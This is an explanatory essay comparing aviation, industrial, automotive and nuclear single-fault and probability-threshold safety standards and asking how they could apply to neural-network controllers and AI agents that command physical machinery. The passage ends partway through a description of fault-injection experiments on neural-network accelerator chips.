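# Can Safety Standards That Bound the Probability of a Single Fault Be Applied to AI Controllers of Physical Machines?

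## What do single-fault and small-probability safety standards require?

Safety standards for aircraft, chemical plants, cars and weapons set out how a dangerous machine may fail, and how often. Many contain a single-fault criterion, a probability threshold, or both. A single-fault criterion requires that no one fault, however unlikely, can cause a catastrophe. A probability threshold sets a fixed upper limit on the chance of a dangerous event, such as one in a billion per hour of flight or one in a million per accident. Regulators first wrote these rules for physical parts such as relays, pumps, wiring and hydraulic lines. Programmable computers reached industrial safety systems in the 1980s. *Functional Safety*, a university course text (Lundteigen, 2026), recounts that many engineers doubted whether computers belonged there. A software fault could stay hidden for a long time until a particular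 operating condition triggered it.

Machines now also run on learned controllers and agents. A learned controller is a control or perception function that engineers fitted to data or reward instead of writing by hand. One example is a neural network that processes a car's camera images and triggers the brakes when a pedestrian is in the road. An agent is a language-model system that plans steps and calls tools, some of which can move physical equipment. A factory operator might ask an agent to run a cleaning cycle, and the agent would work out the sequence and send the commands to the pumps and valves. Whether existing safety standards can govern such machines depends first on what the standards require, which differs between them even where their numbers look similar.

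### Faults, failures and hazards

A fault is a defect or abnormal state in some part of a system, such as a cracked solder joint or a wrong line in a program. The US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) guidance for makers of large aeroplanes, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), defines a failure as an occurrence after which a component no longer functions as intended. This includes malfunction as well as loss of function, so a pump that runs when it should be off has failed, as has one that stops working.

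The FAA does not count errors as failures, though errors may cause failures. An error is a wrong action by a pilot or mechanic, or a mistake in the requirements, design or implementation of a system. This distinction matters much more for software than for a pump, because software does not wear out and nearly everything that goes wrong with it began as somebody's mistake.

A hazard is a potential source of harm. Lundteigen uses a washing machine to show how a hazard turns into an accident. The rotating drum and the water are hazards, but they can hurt people only if someone opens the door while the machine is running. Risk analysts call the trigger that exposes people to the hazard an initiating event. Similarly, an initiating fault is the first thing to go wrong in a chain of events that can end in harm, such as a broken latch on the washing machine's door.

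The FAA defines a single failure as any failure, or any set of failures that the maker cannot show to be independent of each other. If one batch of contaminated fluid stops two hydraulic pumps, that therefore counts as one failure. When the FAA revised its rules, the manufacturer Bombardier asked for a narrower definition that referred to one component or part. The FAA refused because it wants makers to treat a shared cause that disables several parts as a single failure (*System Safety Assessments*, 2024).

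### The rule for large aeroplanes

The US rule for the systems of large passenger aeroplanes is section 25.1309 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations (14 CFR 25.1309). The FAA issued the current version in August 2024. Paragraph (b)(1) requires that each catastrophic failure condition be extremely improbable and not result from a single failure. A catastrophic failure condition is one that would kill several people, usually with the loss of the aeroplane. "Extremely improbable" means that the condition is not expected to occur during the whole operational life of all aeroplanes of that type.

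For the half about single failures, the guidance requires a designer to assume that any one element, component or connection fails during a flight, "regardless of its probability", and to show that the result is not catastrophic. An excellent reliability record does not exempt a part. There is a narrow exception for a failure so implausible that any knowledgeable and experienced person would conclude it would not happen, but the FAA does not let applicants use probabilities to argue for the exception.

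The other half is where numbers come in, although the regulation itself contains no figure for "extremely improbable". The figures stand in the FAA guidance, which pairs each degree of severity with an average probability per flight hour:

- A major failure condition, one that significantly reduces safety margins or adds to the crew's workload, may have a probability on the order of one in 100,000 (10⁻⁵).
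- A hazardous one, which may kill or seriously injure a small number of people, may have a probability on the order of one in ten million (10⁻⁷).
- A catastrophic one may have a probability on the order of one in a billion (10⁻⁹).

To calculate the average, an analyst predicts how many times the condition will occur over the lives of all aeroplanes of the type, then divides by the total hours they will fly. The phrase "on the order of" allows some leeway. The FAA may accept a result up to three times the catastrophic figure because data on component failures are seldom precise. But a calculated average of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour is not enough if experience indicates that the condition can occur.

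An aeroplane can have a low average risk of catastrophe and still be at higher risk on some flights. For example, if a backup valve has failed and no instrument shows it, the crew does not know that one more failure would be disastrous. The FAA calls this a latent failure, and until 2024 its regulations did not prevent it from certifying an aeroplane in which a latent failure plus one other failure could be catastrophic. Paragraph (b)(5) now covers every catastrophic condition that results from two failures, either of which could stay latent for more than one flight. The maker must show that further fault tolerance is impractical. After any single latent failure, the remaining probability of catastrophe must be "remote", defined in the guidance as on the order of 10⁻⁵ per flight hour or less. The probabilities of the latent failures that could combine with each active failure must also add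 up to no more than 1/1000.

The probability of a hidden failure is roughly its failure rate multiplied by the time between checks. A valve that fails once in a million hours and is inspected every thousand hours just meets the 1/1000 limit. The combination of the hidden failure and the second failure must also meet the 10⁻⁹ threshold. If the hidden failure has a probability of 1/1000, the second component can fail at no more than about 10⁻⁶ per hour, because 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁹. If the second component fails at 10⁻⁵ per hour, the hidden failure can have a probability of at most 10⁻⁴ under the FAA guidance.

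Some equipment is entirely exempt from paragraph (b). The FAA exempts jammed flight controls, for instance, because compliance would require numerical probabilities, which it considers impractical to determine for jams. Another section of the regulations instead requires the maker to assume a jam at any position the control surface normally reaches and show that the aeroplane can still land safely.

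### Where one in a billion comes from

The figure of 10⁻⁹ goes back to the certification of Concorde in the 1960s, and the FAA guidance gives its history in an appendix. British regulators took the rate of severe accidents at the time to be about one per million flight hours. They estimated roughly that a tenth of these accidents came from hazards in the design of aircraft systems, which gave a ceiling of one in ten million hours for all such hazards together. Adding up every hazard on an aeroplane to check it against that ceiling proved onerous. So they assumed that an aeroplane has no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

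10⁻⁶ × 1/10 × 1/100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

The number is thus an allocation of allowable risk, based on an old accident rate, a rough share and a convenient round figure. It applies to each failure condition separately, so an aeroplane with five hundred catastrophic conditions, each exactly at the limit, would have five times the risk allowed by the original ceiling. The FAA keeps the value because aeroplanes certified using it together with fail-safe design have had an acceptable record in service. It also states that the British regulators never meant the figure to permit a single failure that leads to catastrophe, however improbable.

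### Integrity levels for industry and cars

Outside aviation, the most widely used standard of this kind is IEC 61508, which the International Electrotechnical Commission first published in 1998. It covers electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems, and the process, rail, nuclear and machinery sectors have built their own standards on it. A safety function is a specific protective action, such as closing a valve when tank pressure rises too high. The standard assigns each safety function one of four safety integrity levels (SILs), depending on how much risk the function has to remove. Each level has a band of permitted failure probability. Lundteigen gives the bands as follows.

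| Level | Dangerous failures per demand (function needed less than once a year) | Dangerous failures per hour (function needed more often, or continuously) |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

A demand is a time when the function has to act. The rate of hazardous events is the rate of demands multiplied by the probability that the function fails on demand. If the pressure in the tank rises too high once a year, and the shut-off function fails on five demands in a thousand, the operator can expect one hazardous event in 200 years. The two columns correspond if there is one demand a year. Because a year has 8,760 hours, a function that fails on one demand in 10,000 then allows about 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ hazardous events per hour.

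Lundteigen notes that engineers treat a failure probability below 10⁻⁵ per demand as unrealistic and redesign the system instead of claiming it. Some industries will not use even SIL 4, although many railway signalling functions meet it. The levels also include requirements that do not involve calculation, such as a minimum hardware fault tolerance, which is the number of faults the equipment can have and still do its job. At the higher levels, this often amounts to a single-fault requirement on the safety function.

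Road vehicles have their own standard, ISO 26262, which adapts IEC 61508 and grades hazards from A to D. For D, the most demanding grade, the target is to keep the probability that random hardware failures defeat a safety goal, such as "the car must not brake without cause", below 10⁻⁸ per hour, averaged over the vehicle's life. Random hardware failures are physical breakdowns that occur at unpredictable times but at a measurable rate. For grades B and C the target is 10⁻⁷. ISO 26262 limits dangerous single faults in hardware rather than banning them outright. At grade D, faults that could defeat the safety goal on their own, with no mechanism to catch them, may make up at most one per cent of the failure rate of the safety-related hardware.

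### The nuclear weapon criteria of 1968

The clearest example of a single-fault rule that includes a probability comes from the United States nuclear arsenal. By the late 1960s, aircraft carrying nuclear weapons had crashed or burned many times, and officials had no common way to state how safe a weapon was. Weaver, an engineer at Sandia National Laboratories, writes in *One in a Million, Given the Accident* that some agencies calculated the chance of a nuclear explosion assuming an accident had already happened, while others also multiplied by the chance of the accident. Nobody could tell whether a stated figure referred to one weapon or all of them, or to one year or a weapon's whole life.

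In a letter of 14 March 1968, Carl Walske, who chaired the committee that linked the Defense Department with the Atomic Energy Commission, set limits per weapon lifetime and per exposure or accident. *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme* (Wolfgang, 2012) reproduces two of the letter's limits. In normal storage and operation, the probability of an unintended nuclear detonation must not exceed one in a billion per weapon lifetime. In abnormal environments, such as a fire or a crash, it must not exceed one in a million per weapon for each exposure or accident. Both limits apply before the weapon receives the signal that prepares it for arming. Weaver includes a third limit among the Walske criteria. If the conventional explosive inside the weapon detonates from a single point, the chance of a nuclear detonation must be below one in a million.

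The limits for accidents and for one-point detonation assume that the initiating fault has happened, so a designer cannot meet them by arguing that bombers seldom crash. The aviation rule on single failures makes the same assumption, but it requires that no catastrophe follow, while Walske allowed a small, stated chance of one. Walske's limits also did not cover the number of accidents, which was left to others. Wolfgang counts 32 accidents with US nuclear weapons. If each had exposed one weapon that exactly met the limit, the combined chance of a nuclear detonation would have been about one in 31,000. Without changes to the weapons, only having fewer accidents could have lowered that chance. The air force did end its airborne alert flights the day after a bomber crashed in Greenland in January 1968.

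Sandia's safety engineers concluded that there had been far too few accidents to estimate from experience whether weapons met the numerical limits, so they turned to design principles intended to make a weapon's behaviour in an accident predictable.

### Why the unit matters

The aviation guidance and the nuclear criteria both use a limit of one in a billion, but the aviation limit is per flight hour and the nuclear limit is per weapon lifetime. A weapon may stay in service for 30 years, about 263,000 hours, which makes the nuclear limit roughly 4 × 10⁻¹⁵ per hour, far below the aviation limit.

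A larger difference lies between limits that assume a fault and limits that include the chance of it. Let *r* be the rate at which an initiating fault occurs, per hour, and let *p* be the probability that catastrophe follows once it has occurred. The rate of catastrophe from that fault is

*h* = *r* × *p*.

An hourly threshold limits *h*, a rule of the form "given an accident" limits *p*, and the single-failure half of the aviation rule in effect requires *p* to be zero. A design can meet one of these limits and fail another. Suppose a bolt breaks once in ten billion hours and always brings down the aeroplane when it does. Its *h* is 10⁻¹⁰, below the aviation threshold of 10⁻⁹, but the design violates the single-failure rule because *p* is 1. Or suppose a sensor gives a false reading once every hundred hours, and a safeguard misses one false reading in a million. This design meets a limit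 of one in a million given the fault, but its *h* is 10⁻⁸, ten times the aviation threshold.

| Limit | What the designer takes as given | Highest permitted value |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation, single failures | Any one failure | No catastrophe |
| Aviation, catastrophic conditions | Nothing | About 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, for each condition |
| Aviation, after a hidden failure | One hidden failure | About 10⁻⁵ per flight hour |
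| IEC 61508, SIL 4, rare demands | A demand on the safety function | 10⁻⁴ per demand |
| IEC 61508, SIL 4, frequent demands | Nothing | 10⁻⁸ per hour |
| ISO 26262, grade D hardware | Nothing | 10⁻⁸ per hour |
| Nuclear, one-point detonation | The explosive detonates at one point | 10⁻⁶ per such detonation |
| Nuclear, abnormal environments | An accident | 10⁻⁶ per weapon and accident |
| Nuclear, normal environments | Ordinary storage and use | 10⁻⁹ per weapon lifetime |

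Hourly limits are attractive when engineers know *r* well, as they often do for mass-produced parts. Limits on *p* suit faults whose frequency nobody can predict, such as plane crashes. At least at first sight, a neural network's error rate in service is more like the frequency of plane crashes than the failure rate of a mass-produced part.

### Three readings of the criterion

The rule that "no single fault may cause a catastrophe" can mean three different things when applied to a learned controller or an agent, depending on what counts as the fault. A probability threshold such as one in a million is ambiguous in the same way.

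On the hardware reading, the fault is a physical breakdown in the computer that runs the network. For example, a flipped memory bit, a failed processor core or a loose cable could make the braking network described above send a command that it would not have sent on working equipment. This reading is the closest to the text of the standards. ISO 26262 sets a numerical target for such faults, and the aviation rule requires the designer to assume the breakdown happens and trace its effects. This reading does not cover how well the network recognises pedestrians, so a car could meet the hardware target in full and still run someone over because the network, on a working chip, mistook a person in a dark coat for a shadow.

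The output reading takes that mistake itself as the fault. Most people have this reading in mind when they ask whether an AI system is safe enough, but it fits the standards less well. The FAA classes a flaw in requirements or design as an error, not a failure. *System Design and Analysis* (1988), the FAA's guidance until the 2024 revision, stated that its methods did not in general apply directly to software, because it was not feasible to assess the number or kinds of errors left after development and testing. Where exhaustive testing is impossible, the FAA now asks makers of complex systems to use development assurance, a disciplined process for finding and correcting mistakes. It also does not ask for probabilities of pilot error, since it does not consider such figures feasible. So the one-in-a-billion threshold has never been a measured bound on wrong decisions by programs or people.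 Anyone applying it to a network's outputs has to specify which inputs the probability covers, how often each occurs, and what counts as wrong.

Under the containment reading, the designer assumes that the controller may produce any output, including the worst one, and limits the chance that harm follows. This requires no claim about how often the controller is wrong. For the factory agent, the designer would assume a command to open a drain valve on a tank full of hot acid, and would then show that a separate interlock keeps the valve shut. It would not matter whether the command came from a broken chip, a gap in the training data or a malicious instruction hidden in a document the agent had read. This requirement has the same form as Walske's limit for accidents, and the designer must meet it with evidence about whatever stands between the network and the machinery, rather than about the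 network itself.

The unit matters most on this reading. A controller that issues ten commands a second issues 36,000 an hour. If one in 10,000 is unsafe, the safeguard has to stop an average of 3.6 unsafe commands an hour. If it misses one in a million of those, independently each time, unsafe commands get through at a rate of 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. That is 3,600 times the aviation threshold if each would be catastrophic. A limit that seems strict for a bomber crash, which a weapon will probably never be in, can be lax for a controller that makes mistakes all day. Containment also depends on the safeguard being separate from the controller. If one cause could both produce the unsafe command and disable the interlock, the two count as a single failure under the FAA's definition, and the designer has to assume that it happens.

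## What must be true of failures for the arithmetic to work?

No manufacturer can fly an aeroplane for a billion hours before selling it, so engineers calculate the chance of a catastrophe from the failure rates of individual parts, which they know from experience with many copies of each part. If a pump and its backup each fail once in 100,000 hours, the chance that both fail in the same hour is 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰, a tenth of the aviation threshold for a catastrophic condition.

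The multiplication works only if four things are true:

- The analyst has listed every way in which each part can fail.
- Each of these failure modes has a stable rate, which the analyst knows from use in the field.
- The parts fail independently, or the analyst has measured how often they fail together.
- The analyst knows what each failure does to the machine.

The FAA's 2024 guidance, *AC 25.1309-1B*, says that makers of large aeroplanes should justify their assumptions about the modes, rates, effects and independence of failures. If they cannot validate a critical assumption, they should build extra caution into the analysis or the design, or show that the conclusion holds despite the uncertainty.

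### Listing the ways a part can fail

In a failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), the analyst takes each part in turn, lists the specific ways it can fail, and traces the effect of each failure on the whole machine. For example, a shut-off system on a pressurised tank might have a pressure sensor, a controller and a valve in the inlet pipe. The controller closes the valve when the sensor's reading passes a limit. A short FMEA might look like this.

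| Part | Failure mode | Effect | When staff find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Reads too high | Valve closes without need | At once |
| Sensor | Sticks at a normal reading | Valve stays open when pressure rises | At the next test |
| Controller | Sends no closing command | Valve stays open when pressure rises | At the next test |
| Valve | Sticks open | Valve stays open when pressure rises | At the next test |
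| Valve | Closes by itself | Inflow stops | At once |

Two of these failures stop production but hurt nobody. The other three are dangerous and latent, meaning the system seems to work until the pressure rises or a technician tests it.

The table's reliability depends on the entries in its second column. The FAA warns that this kind of analysis typically identifies only a component's dominant failure modes, and that less obvious ones may matter too. It gives the example of an intermittent short circuit in a signal path that prevents a monitor from detecting that the signal is wrong.

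The FAA does not consider it feasible to exhaustively analyze every part of a modern microcircuit. Analysts instead list failures of function, such as "no output" or "wrong output", and make up for the lost detail with conservative assumptions. For example, they can assume that every failure mode of a chip leads to the condition they are worried about. They then need only the chip's total failure rate, so leaving a failure mode out of the table doesn't affect the result. The containment reading applies the same idea to a learned controller.

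### Combining failures in a fault tree

A fault tree works in the opposite direction, from the event to avoid, such as "pressure rises and the inflow continues", down to the combinations of failures that would cause it. An OR gate joins failures when any one of them is enough, and adding their probabilities gives a close approximation if those probabilities are small. If the failures must all occur, an AND gate joins them, and their probabilities multiply provided the failures are independent.

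Suppose the three dangerous failures in the table have rates of 3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour for the sensor, 10⁻⁷ for the controller and 6 × 10⁻⁷ for the valve. Any one of them disables the shut-off, so the rates add up to 10⁻⁶ per hour. If a technician tests the system every 1,000 hours, the probability that it is already broken reaches about 10⁻⁶ × 1,000 = 1/1000 just before a test. The plant then adds a second channel with its own sensor, controller and valve in the same pipe. Either valve can stop the inflow, so the shut-off is disabled only if both channels fail, and the probability of that just before a test is 1/1000 × 1/1000, or one in a million.

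A minimal cut set is a set of events that is enough to cause the top event, but would not be if any one of them were removed. The two-channel system has nine, each pairing one failure in the first channel with one in the second. The single-fault criterion forbids cut sets with only one member, so analysts can find a violation in the fault tree before assigning any probabilities. If the plant connected both controllers to the same sensor to save money, "sensor sticks" would become such a set. Its probability of 3 × 10⁻⁴ would make the top event about 300 times more likely.

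The FAA works through a larger example for a flight of two and a half hours, in which one cut set consists of three failures. The first is active, with a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, so its probability during the flight is 5 × 10⁻⁵. The other two are latent. The second failure has a rate of 4 × 10⁻⁶ per hour and can persist for 1,000 hours, which gives 4 × 10⁻³. The third has a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour and can persist for 100 hours, which gives 5 × 10⁻⁴. The product is 10⁻¹⁰ per flight, or 4 × 10⁻¹¹ per flight hour. None of the three parts is especially reliable, so the tiny result comes almost entirely from the claim that they fail independently.

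### Rates that stay constant

Multiplying a rate by a time is a shortcut for the constant-rate model, which engineers also call the exponential model. If a part fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, the probability that it fails within *t* hours is

*P* = 1 − e^(−λ*t*).

When λ*t* is small, *P* is almost equal to λ*t*. For a rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour over 1,000 hours, the formula gives 0.0009995, and λ*t* is 0.001.

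A constant failure rate means that a valve that has worked for ten years is as likely to fail in the next hour as a new one. In practice, some valves fail early because of manufacturing defects, and old ones wear out. The FAA therefore tells manufacturers to use the failure rate from the period in between and, where wear could affect the part within the aeroplane's life, to work out when to replace it.

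A constant failure rate also lets engineers estimate a small rate in a reasonable time. Under this model, a thousand valves running for a thousand hours each provide as much evidence as one valve running for a million hours. Six failures in ten million valve-hours suggest the rate of 6 × 10⁻⁷ per hour used above. The sampled valves and their surroundings must resemble those in the new design. The FAA asks for the service history of the same or similar components in the same or similar environment, and for a rate that includes all causes of failure.

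Wear can undermine two assumptions at once: that failure rates are constant and that failures are independent. If a plant fits two valves from one batch on the same day and works them equally hard, their failure rates will rise together as they age, and they will tend to wear out at about the same time. The FAA asks makers to account for ageing when they schedule maintenance for redundant parts of this kind.

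### Shared causes and the beta factor

A fault tree can include only the shared causes that the analyst has thought of, such as a common sensor. It may miss others, such as a technician miscalibrating both sensors on the same afternoon or a cold night freezing both valves. These are common-cause failures, and the simplest way to allow for them is the beta-factor model. In this model, a fraction β of each channel's failures comes from causes that disable every channel in the group at once, as PTC's *Beta Factor Model* explains. The remaining fraction, 1 − β, occur independently in each channel. An example with two computer disks in ReliaSoft's *The Beta Factor Method* therefore starts by multiplying each disk's failure rate by 1 − β.

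If each channel fails on a fraction *p* of demands, two channels both fail on about

β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)²

of them. Let *p* be one in 1,000 and let β be 5%. The shared causes contribute 0.05 × 10⁻³ = 5 × 10⁻⁵. The independent failures contribute (0.95 × 10⁻³)², which is about 9 × 10⁻⁷. The total is 5.1 in 100,000, some fifty times worse than the one in a million that independence would give. A third channel reduces the independent part to less than one in a billion but leaves the shared part alone, so the total falls by less than 2%.

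| Share of failures with a common cause (β) | Two channels | Three channels |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 2% | 2.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 5% | 5.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10% | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ |

The model somewhat understates the benefit of a third channel because it assumes that every shared cause disables all three. A real frost might freeze two valves but not the third. More elaborate models allow for partial failures but need more data. The basic lesson does not depend on this simplification. With *p* at one in 1,000, the probability that both channels fail in a two-channel system doubles if just one failure in a thousand has a common cause.

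So the answer depends mainly on β, and few plants see enough shared failures to measure it. The first values came from historical failure records. SINTEF's *Common cause failures in safety instrumented systems* covers several methods for estimating β for a particular plant, including one by Humphreys and those in IEC 61508 and IEC 62061, a related standard for machinery. The IEC 61508 method is a checklist of 37 questions about defences against shared causes. Experts set the points for each answer by engineering judgement, and the total score determines β. Once β is above about 1%, the two-channel result is close to β × *p*. With the checklist method, that result is only partly a measurement, because it multiplies a measured failure rate by a factor based on a score for good practice.

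Aviation does not allow this compromise for catastrophic conditions. The FAA counts failures with a common cause as a single failure, so a maker who claimed a β of 5% would be admitting that one failure in twenty breaks the rule. The maker has to find the shared causes and design them out. The FAA describes three studies for this. The first covers equipment installed close together, where a fault in one system could damage its neighbour. The second covers outside events such as bird strikes, burst tyres and lightning. The third covers errors in specification, design, manufacturing and maintenance that could affect several systems alike. These studies don't produce probabilities, but they justify the analyst in multiplying the systems' failure probabilities together.

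### Knowing what a failure does

The probability limit for a failure depends on its effect. In the aviation guidance, a major condition is allowed to occur 10,000 times as often as a catastrophic one, and the single-failure rule covers only catastrophic conditions. An analyst who misjudges the effect can therefore approve a design that the rules forbid, even if every failure rate is correct.

A failure's effects often depend on how people respond. The FAA lets manufacturers assume the crew will correct a problem if the crew can recognise it and the correction does not overload them. The analysis then assumes the crew makes the correction without error.

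The Boeing 737 MAX had software, the Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), that could automatically push the aeroplane's nose down. MCAS used a sensor that measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Two of these aeroplanes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019. Daniels and Tudor (2022) write in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* that the software implemented its requirements correctly in both accidents. Those requirements caused it to apply full nose-down trim after the sensor failed.

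If the safety assessment had recorded that effect as catastrophic, the single-failure rule would have barred the design, however reliable the sensor was. The aeroplane passed certification, so the assessment had understated the effect's severity. Neither a better estimate of the sensor's failure rate nor a search for bugs in the code would have helped.

### Random and systematic failure

The broken sensor on the 737 MAX was a random hardware failure, and engineers can estimate the rate of such failures from records of thousands of similar sensors. The flawed software requirement was a systematic failure, because every copy of the software had the flaw from the first day and behaved the same way whenever the same conditions arose.

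Systematic failures can happen when nothing has broken. In 1993 an Airbus A320 overran the runway at Warsaw. According to Daniels and Tudor, one factor was a rule that the ground spoilers and reverse thrust could not operate until both main landing-gear legs registered the aeroplane's weight. This delayed the braking. The designers had not foreseen a landing in which the rule would be dangerous.

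The distinction is not quite the same as the one between hardware and software. Engineers describe complex chips in a language much like a programming language, and Daniels and Tudor note that such chips can fail in ways very similar to software. A chip can therefore have a random failure rate for its transistors and also a design flaw that no such rate covers.

Redundancy gives little protection against systematic failures. If two computers run the same program on the same input, they make the same mistake, so in the beta-factor model β is 1 for that mistake and the second channel gives no protection against it. Separately written programs do better, but in a 1986 experiment they failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

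Standards therefore treat the two kinds of failure differently. Lundteigen explains that IEC 61508 handles systematic faults separately from the reliability calculation, because the calculation cannot always include them. Developers have to avoid and correct these faults until their impact is negligible. Part 3 of the standard sets requirements for doing this in software, covering the development process and the choice of programming methods and tools.

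In civil aviation, the corresponding document for software is DO-178C, published in 2011 by the standards body RTCA. It assigns each program a level, and the FAA asks that the rigour of development match how severe the effects of a malfunction could be. Developers must identify all the requirements, check that they are complete and correct, and verify that the design meets them. Daniels and Tudor quote a warning in DO-178C that a software level does not imply a failure rate, and that safety assessments cannot use levels as they use hardware failure rates. DO-178C offers no guidance on methods that predict reliability from measures such as the rate at which developers find defects. When it was written, these methods did not give results "in which confidence can be placed".

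The practical reason for leaving software errors out of the fault tree, which the FAA gave in 1988, is that nobody can tell how many remain in a program after testing. Any probability entered for them would be a guess, and because probabilities multiply, a guess of 10⁻⁶ for one program could make a weak design look excellent. But leaving the number out makes the calculated total depend on the judgement that careful development has made software mistakes rare enough to ignore.

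IEC 61508 makes some use of numbers for software. It recommends statistical testing as one of several techniques, most strongly at the highest integrity level, and an optional annex gives the amount of failure-free operation that would support each level. Engineers and statisticians have argued for decades about whether such figures are meaningful.

### The dispute over software failure rates

Daniels and Tudor argue that software in general does not have a failure rate. Mechanical parts have failure rates because they corrode, crack and vary in manufacture, and programs do none of these things. In their view, the probability that a program will work is either one or zero, depending on whether it contains a mistake that the conditions will trigger.

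Bev Littlewood, Peter Ladkin, Lorenzo Strigini and other specialists in software reliability take the other side. They accept that a program which fails in certain circumstances will always fail when exactly those circumstances recur. But in a 2016 paper, which Daniels and Tudor quote, Ladkin and Littlewood reply that the randomness comes from outside the code, because nobody knows when the program will next receive an input that makes it fail.

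Suppose the program in the tank's controller mishandles any pressure rise faster than a certain speed. The code is deterministic, but if one pressure rise in 5,000 is that fast, and the fast rises come in no particular order, the controller will fail on one demand in 5,000 on average. Its failure probability is the sum of the probabilities of all the inputs it gets wrong. A statistician could estimate it from a record of demands without reading the code.

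This answers the claim that deterministic things cannot have failure rates. Whether the usual formulas apply to a particular program is a harder matter. Many of them treat its runs as a Bernoulli process, a series of trials with two possible outcomes, like tosses of a coin. Each trial must have the same probability of failure and must not depend on earlier ones. Daniels and Tudor offer several cases in which this goes wrong:

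- A program adds one to a counter each time it runs. The counter has room for values up to 65,535 and then returns to zero, which produces a wrong output. The program works 65,535 times in a row and is certain to fail the next time.
- A program cannot handle 29 February. Someone who starts it on 1 March 2016 sees 35,040 hours without a failure by the end of 28 February 2020, and it fails the next day.
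- A million copies of a program run for an hour each. For valves with a constant failure rate, this would be as good as a million hours on one copy. For software, it provides no assurance that any copy will last two hours, since a program might, for instance, slowly fill its memory and then crash.

Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, replies that the counter example is not a Bernoulli process, because each run depends on the previous ones. To use the Bernoulli model, an engineer must first define a trial. Ladkin describes a device that shuts down a nuclear reactor when a warning signal stays on for a set time. The trial begins with every memory cell at a known value, continues with the warning signal, and ends when the device either sends the shutdown command or fails to. Resetting the memory after each command removes any influence of past trials. The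 model covers only failures to act, so false alarms need a separate analysis.

In the leap-day example, the date is an input like any other. Littlewood and Strigini (2022), in *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor*, call it a textbook mistake to test on some dates and draw conclusions about all of them. They add that statisticians have methods for programs with memory and for failure probabilities that change.

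These replies preserve the mathematics, but an analyst can sample the date properly only if they know that it matters. Daniels and Tudor point out that it is very difficult to identify everything in a program's surroundings that it depends on. An analyst who overlooks a dependence will get a reassuring number and no sign that anything is wrong.

The two sides disagree less about simple devices. Littlewood and Strigini consider the Bernoulli model reasonable for reactor protection systems, where a year may pass between demands and one outcome is unlikely to affect the next. The main software-based protection system of the British reactor Sizewell B was allowed to fail on at most one demand in 1,000, and statistical testing eventually showed with high confidence that it met this target. The target could be so modest because the reactor had other protection, including a hard-wired secondary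 system. Daniels and Tudor concede that the assumptions might hold for an interlock that follows simple logical rules and has no memory.

They also agree that testing before a system enters service cannot demonstrate a figure such as 10⁻⁹ per hour, but they disagree about what to do instead. Daniels and Tudor would rely on disciplined development and mathematical proof. They write that in nearly 30 years, no loss of an airliner in passenger service had been blamed on software that met DO-178B or its successor but failed to implement its own requirements. Littlewood and Strigini find this record impressive but object that citing it is itself a statistical argument, and a loose one. A proper version would have to show that most systems achieved 10⁻⁹ and that following the standard was the reason. Even then, they expect that the remaining doubt about the next aircraft type would imply too high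 a chance of catastrophe over its lifetime, unless evidence from testing and operation reduced that doubt.

The service record, as worded, leaves out accidents in which software correctly implemented a dangerous requirement, such as those of the 737 MAX. Daniels and Tudor call requirements the weak link. Proving that a program meets its requirements does not fix errors in the requirements themselves.

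Littlewood's side has the stronger argument that software can have a failure probability. But that probability belongs to a program in particular operating conditions, and it can change far more abruptly than a valve's failure rate. A valve wears out somewhat sooner in a hotter plant, but when the European rocket Ariane 5 reused software that had worked on Ariane 4, the different flight conditions led to a catastrophic failure. An attacker can cause an equally abrupt change by choosing inputs that trigger a fault, however rarely those inputs would occur by chance.

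To estimate the failure probability of software, an analyst therefore needs to know how often each relevant condition occurs, and even aviation has few such figures. The FAA publishes a short table of probabilities that makers may use for weather and flight conditions. For some entries, including air colder than −70 °C, it lists no accepted data, and makers must assume the condition is certain to occur or justify a lower value. For flight conditions that call for a stall warning, the table gives both one flight in a hundred, from in-service observation, and four in a million, from a 2017 study by the Netherlands Aerospace Centre. If a program failed only in those conditions, the analyst's choice of figure would change its estimated failure probability per flight by a factor of 2,500.

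## Do the standards still work for the hardware that runs a neural network?

The hardware reading of the criterion covers only physical breakdowns, such as a failed memory cell. Engineers can estimate how often a memory cell fails without knowing how often it snows or children run into the road. The chips that run neural networks contain the same kinds of memory cells, registers and wiring as other chips, so engineers can list the ways they fail and measure the rates. Researchers mainly study soft errors, in which a high-energy particle strikes the chip and turns a stored 0 into a 1 or a 1 into a 0. The cell is undamaged and works normally once the chip writes new data to it.

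The effect of such a failure is harder to work out in a neural network. A network's behaviour depends on its weights, which are numbers set during training, and a large model has billions of them. In the shut-off controller on the pressurised tank, an engineer could look up which memory cell holds the pressure limit and work out what happens if it changes. Nobody has a list of what each weight in a network is for. A flipped bit in one weight may change nothing, while the same flip in another may make the network label a truck as a bird.

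### From a flipped bit to a failure rate

Engineers find out what these faults do by causing them on purpose, a method known as fault injection. An early study by Li, Hari and colleagues (2017), *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep Learning Neural Network (DNN) Accelerators and Applications*, applied it to accelerators, chips built for the multiplications that make up most of a network's work. They simulated an existing accelerator design, Eyeriss, running four networks that classify images. The method works like this:

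1. Run the network on an image without any fault and record the label it ranks highest.
2. Choose a part of the chip, such as one of its buffers (small on-chip memories), and pick a bit in it at random.
3. Run the network on the same image again and flip that bit during the run.
4. Compare the two results. If the top label has changed, count the fault as harmful.
5. Repeat this with thousands of random faults to find the share that are harmful. Li and colleagues injected 3,000 per component.
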